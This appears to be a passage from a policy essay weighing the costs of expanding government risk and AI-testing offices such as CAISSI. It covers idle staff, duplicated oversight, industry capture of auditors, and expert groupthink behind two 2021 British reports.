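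The risk of idle staff is a serious objection to a permanent team for an unusual hazard, but a weak one to CAISSI, which already has more tasks than its staff can handle. An auditing office would also have regular work. For skills that a government needs only in a crisis, a reserve or an existing university team is usually better than a permanent team.

Duplication is useful when two groups examine the same evidence separately, as the centres that tracked 2024 YR4 did, but wasteful when several bodies ask the same officials for the same documents. British departments already answer to the National Audit Office, a parliamentary committee on public spending, the NSRA panels and the red team, and will soon answer to the Academy's panels too. A new preparedness office should replace some of these bodies. In the United States, IFP notes that much of CAISI's work overlaps with that of another NIST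 laboratory and suggests moving money from one to the other.

### Who would have too much influence?

Putting a country's expertise in one office makes the expertise easier to find, but it also spreads the office's mistakes further. The office the Lords committee proposed would at first reduce this problem, because it would add an independent opinion to the departments' own. Over time, though, departments might write their plans to satisfy the office's standards, and if those standards left out a danger, every plan could leave it out too. Ministers would still need to hear from people outside the office, as Sweden's Covid-19 commission concluded about the country's public health agency.

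Industry would have several ways to influence a larger CAISSI. Under Mahmood's plan, CAISSI would both test companies' models and help those companies ask for deregulation. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISSI's. If AI companies chose and paid their own auditors under the Great American AI Act, an auditor who found too many faults might lose business. A government could reduce these risks by giving a separate office the job of helping industry, barring companies from funding tests of their own models, and assigning auditors to companies.

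Experts who all come from one school of thought can also capture an office, even without any commercial interest. The people involved in the two British reports of 2021 had many ties to one another. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as did all three contributors to the report's biosecurity section. His two co-authors were affiliates of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Lord Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Lord Browne, a visiting researcher there, both endorsed *Future Proof* and sat on the Lords committee.

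This was not improper, since few people studied such risks and the committee heard from 85 witnesses, but ministers should not treat the two reports as independent support for a Chief Risk Officer. Hiring mainly from one group could also narrow the office's work. People who worry about human extinction might neglect floods and power cuts, and flood specialists might never look seriously at AI. Open recruitment and fixed terms would help, especially if the office also had to publish its experts' disagreements.
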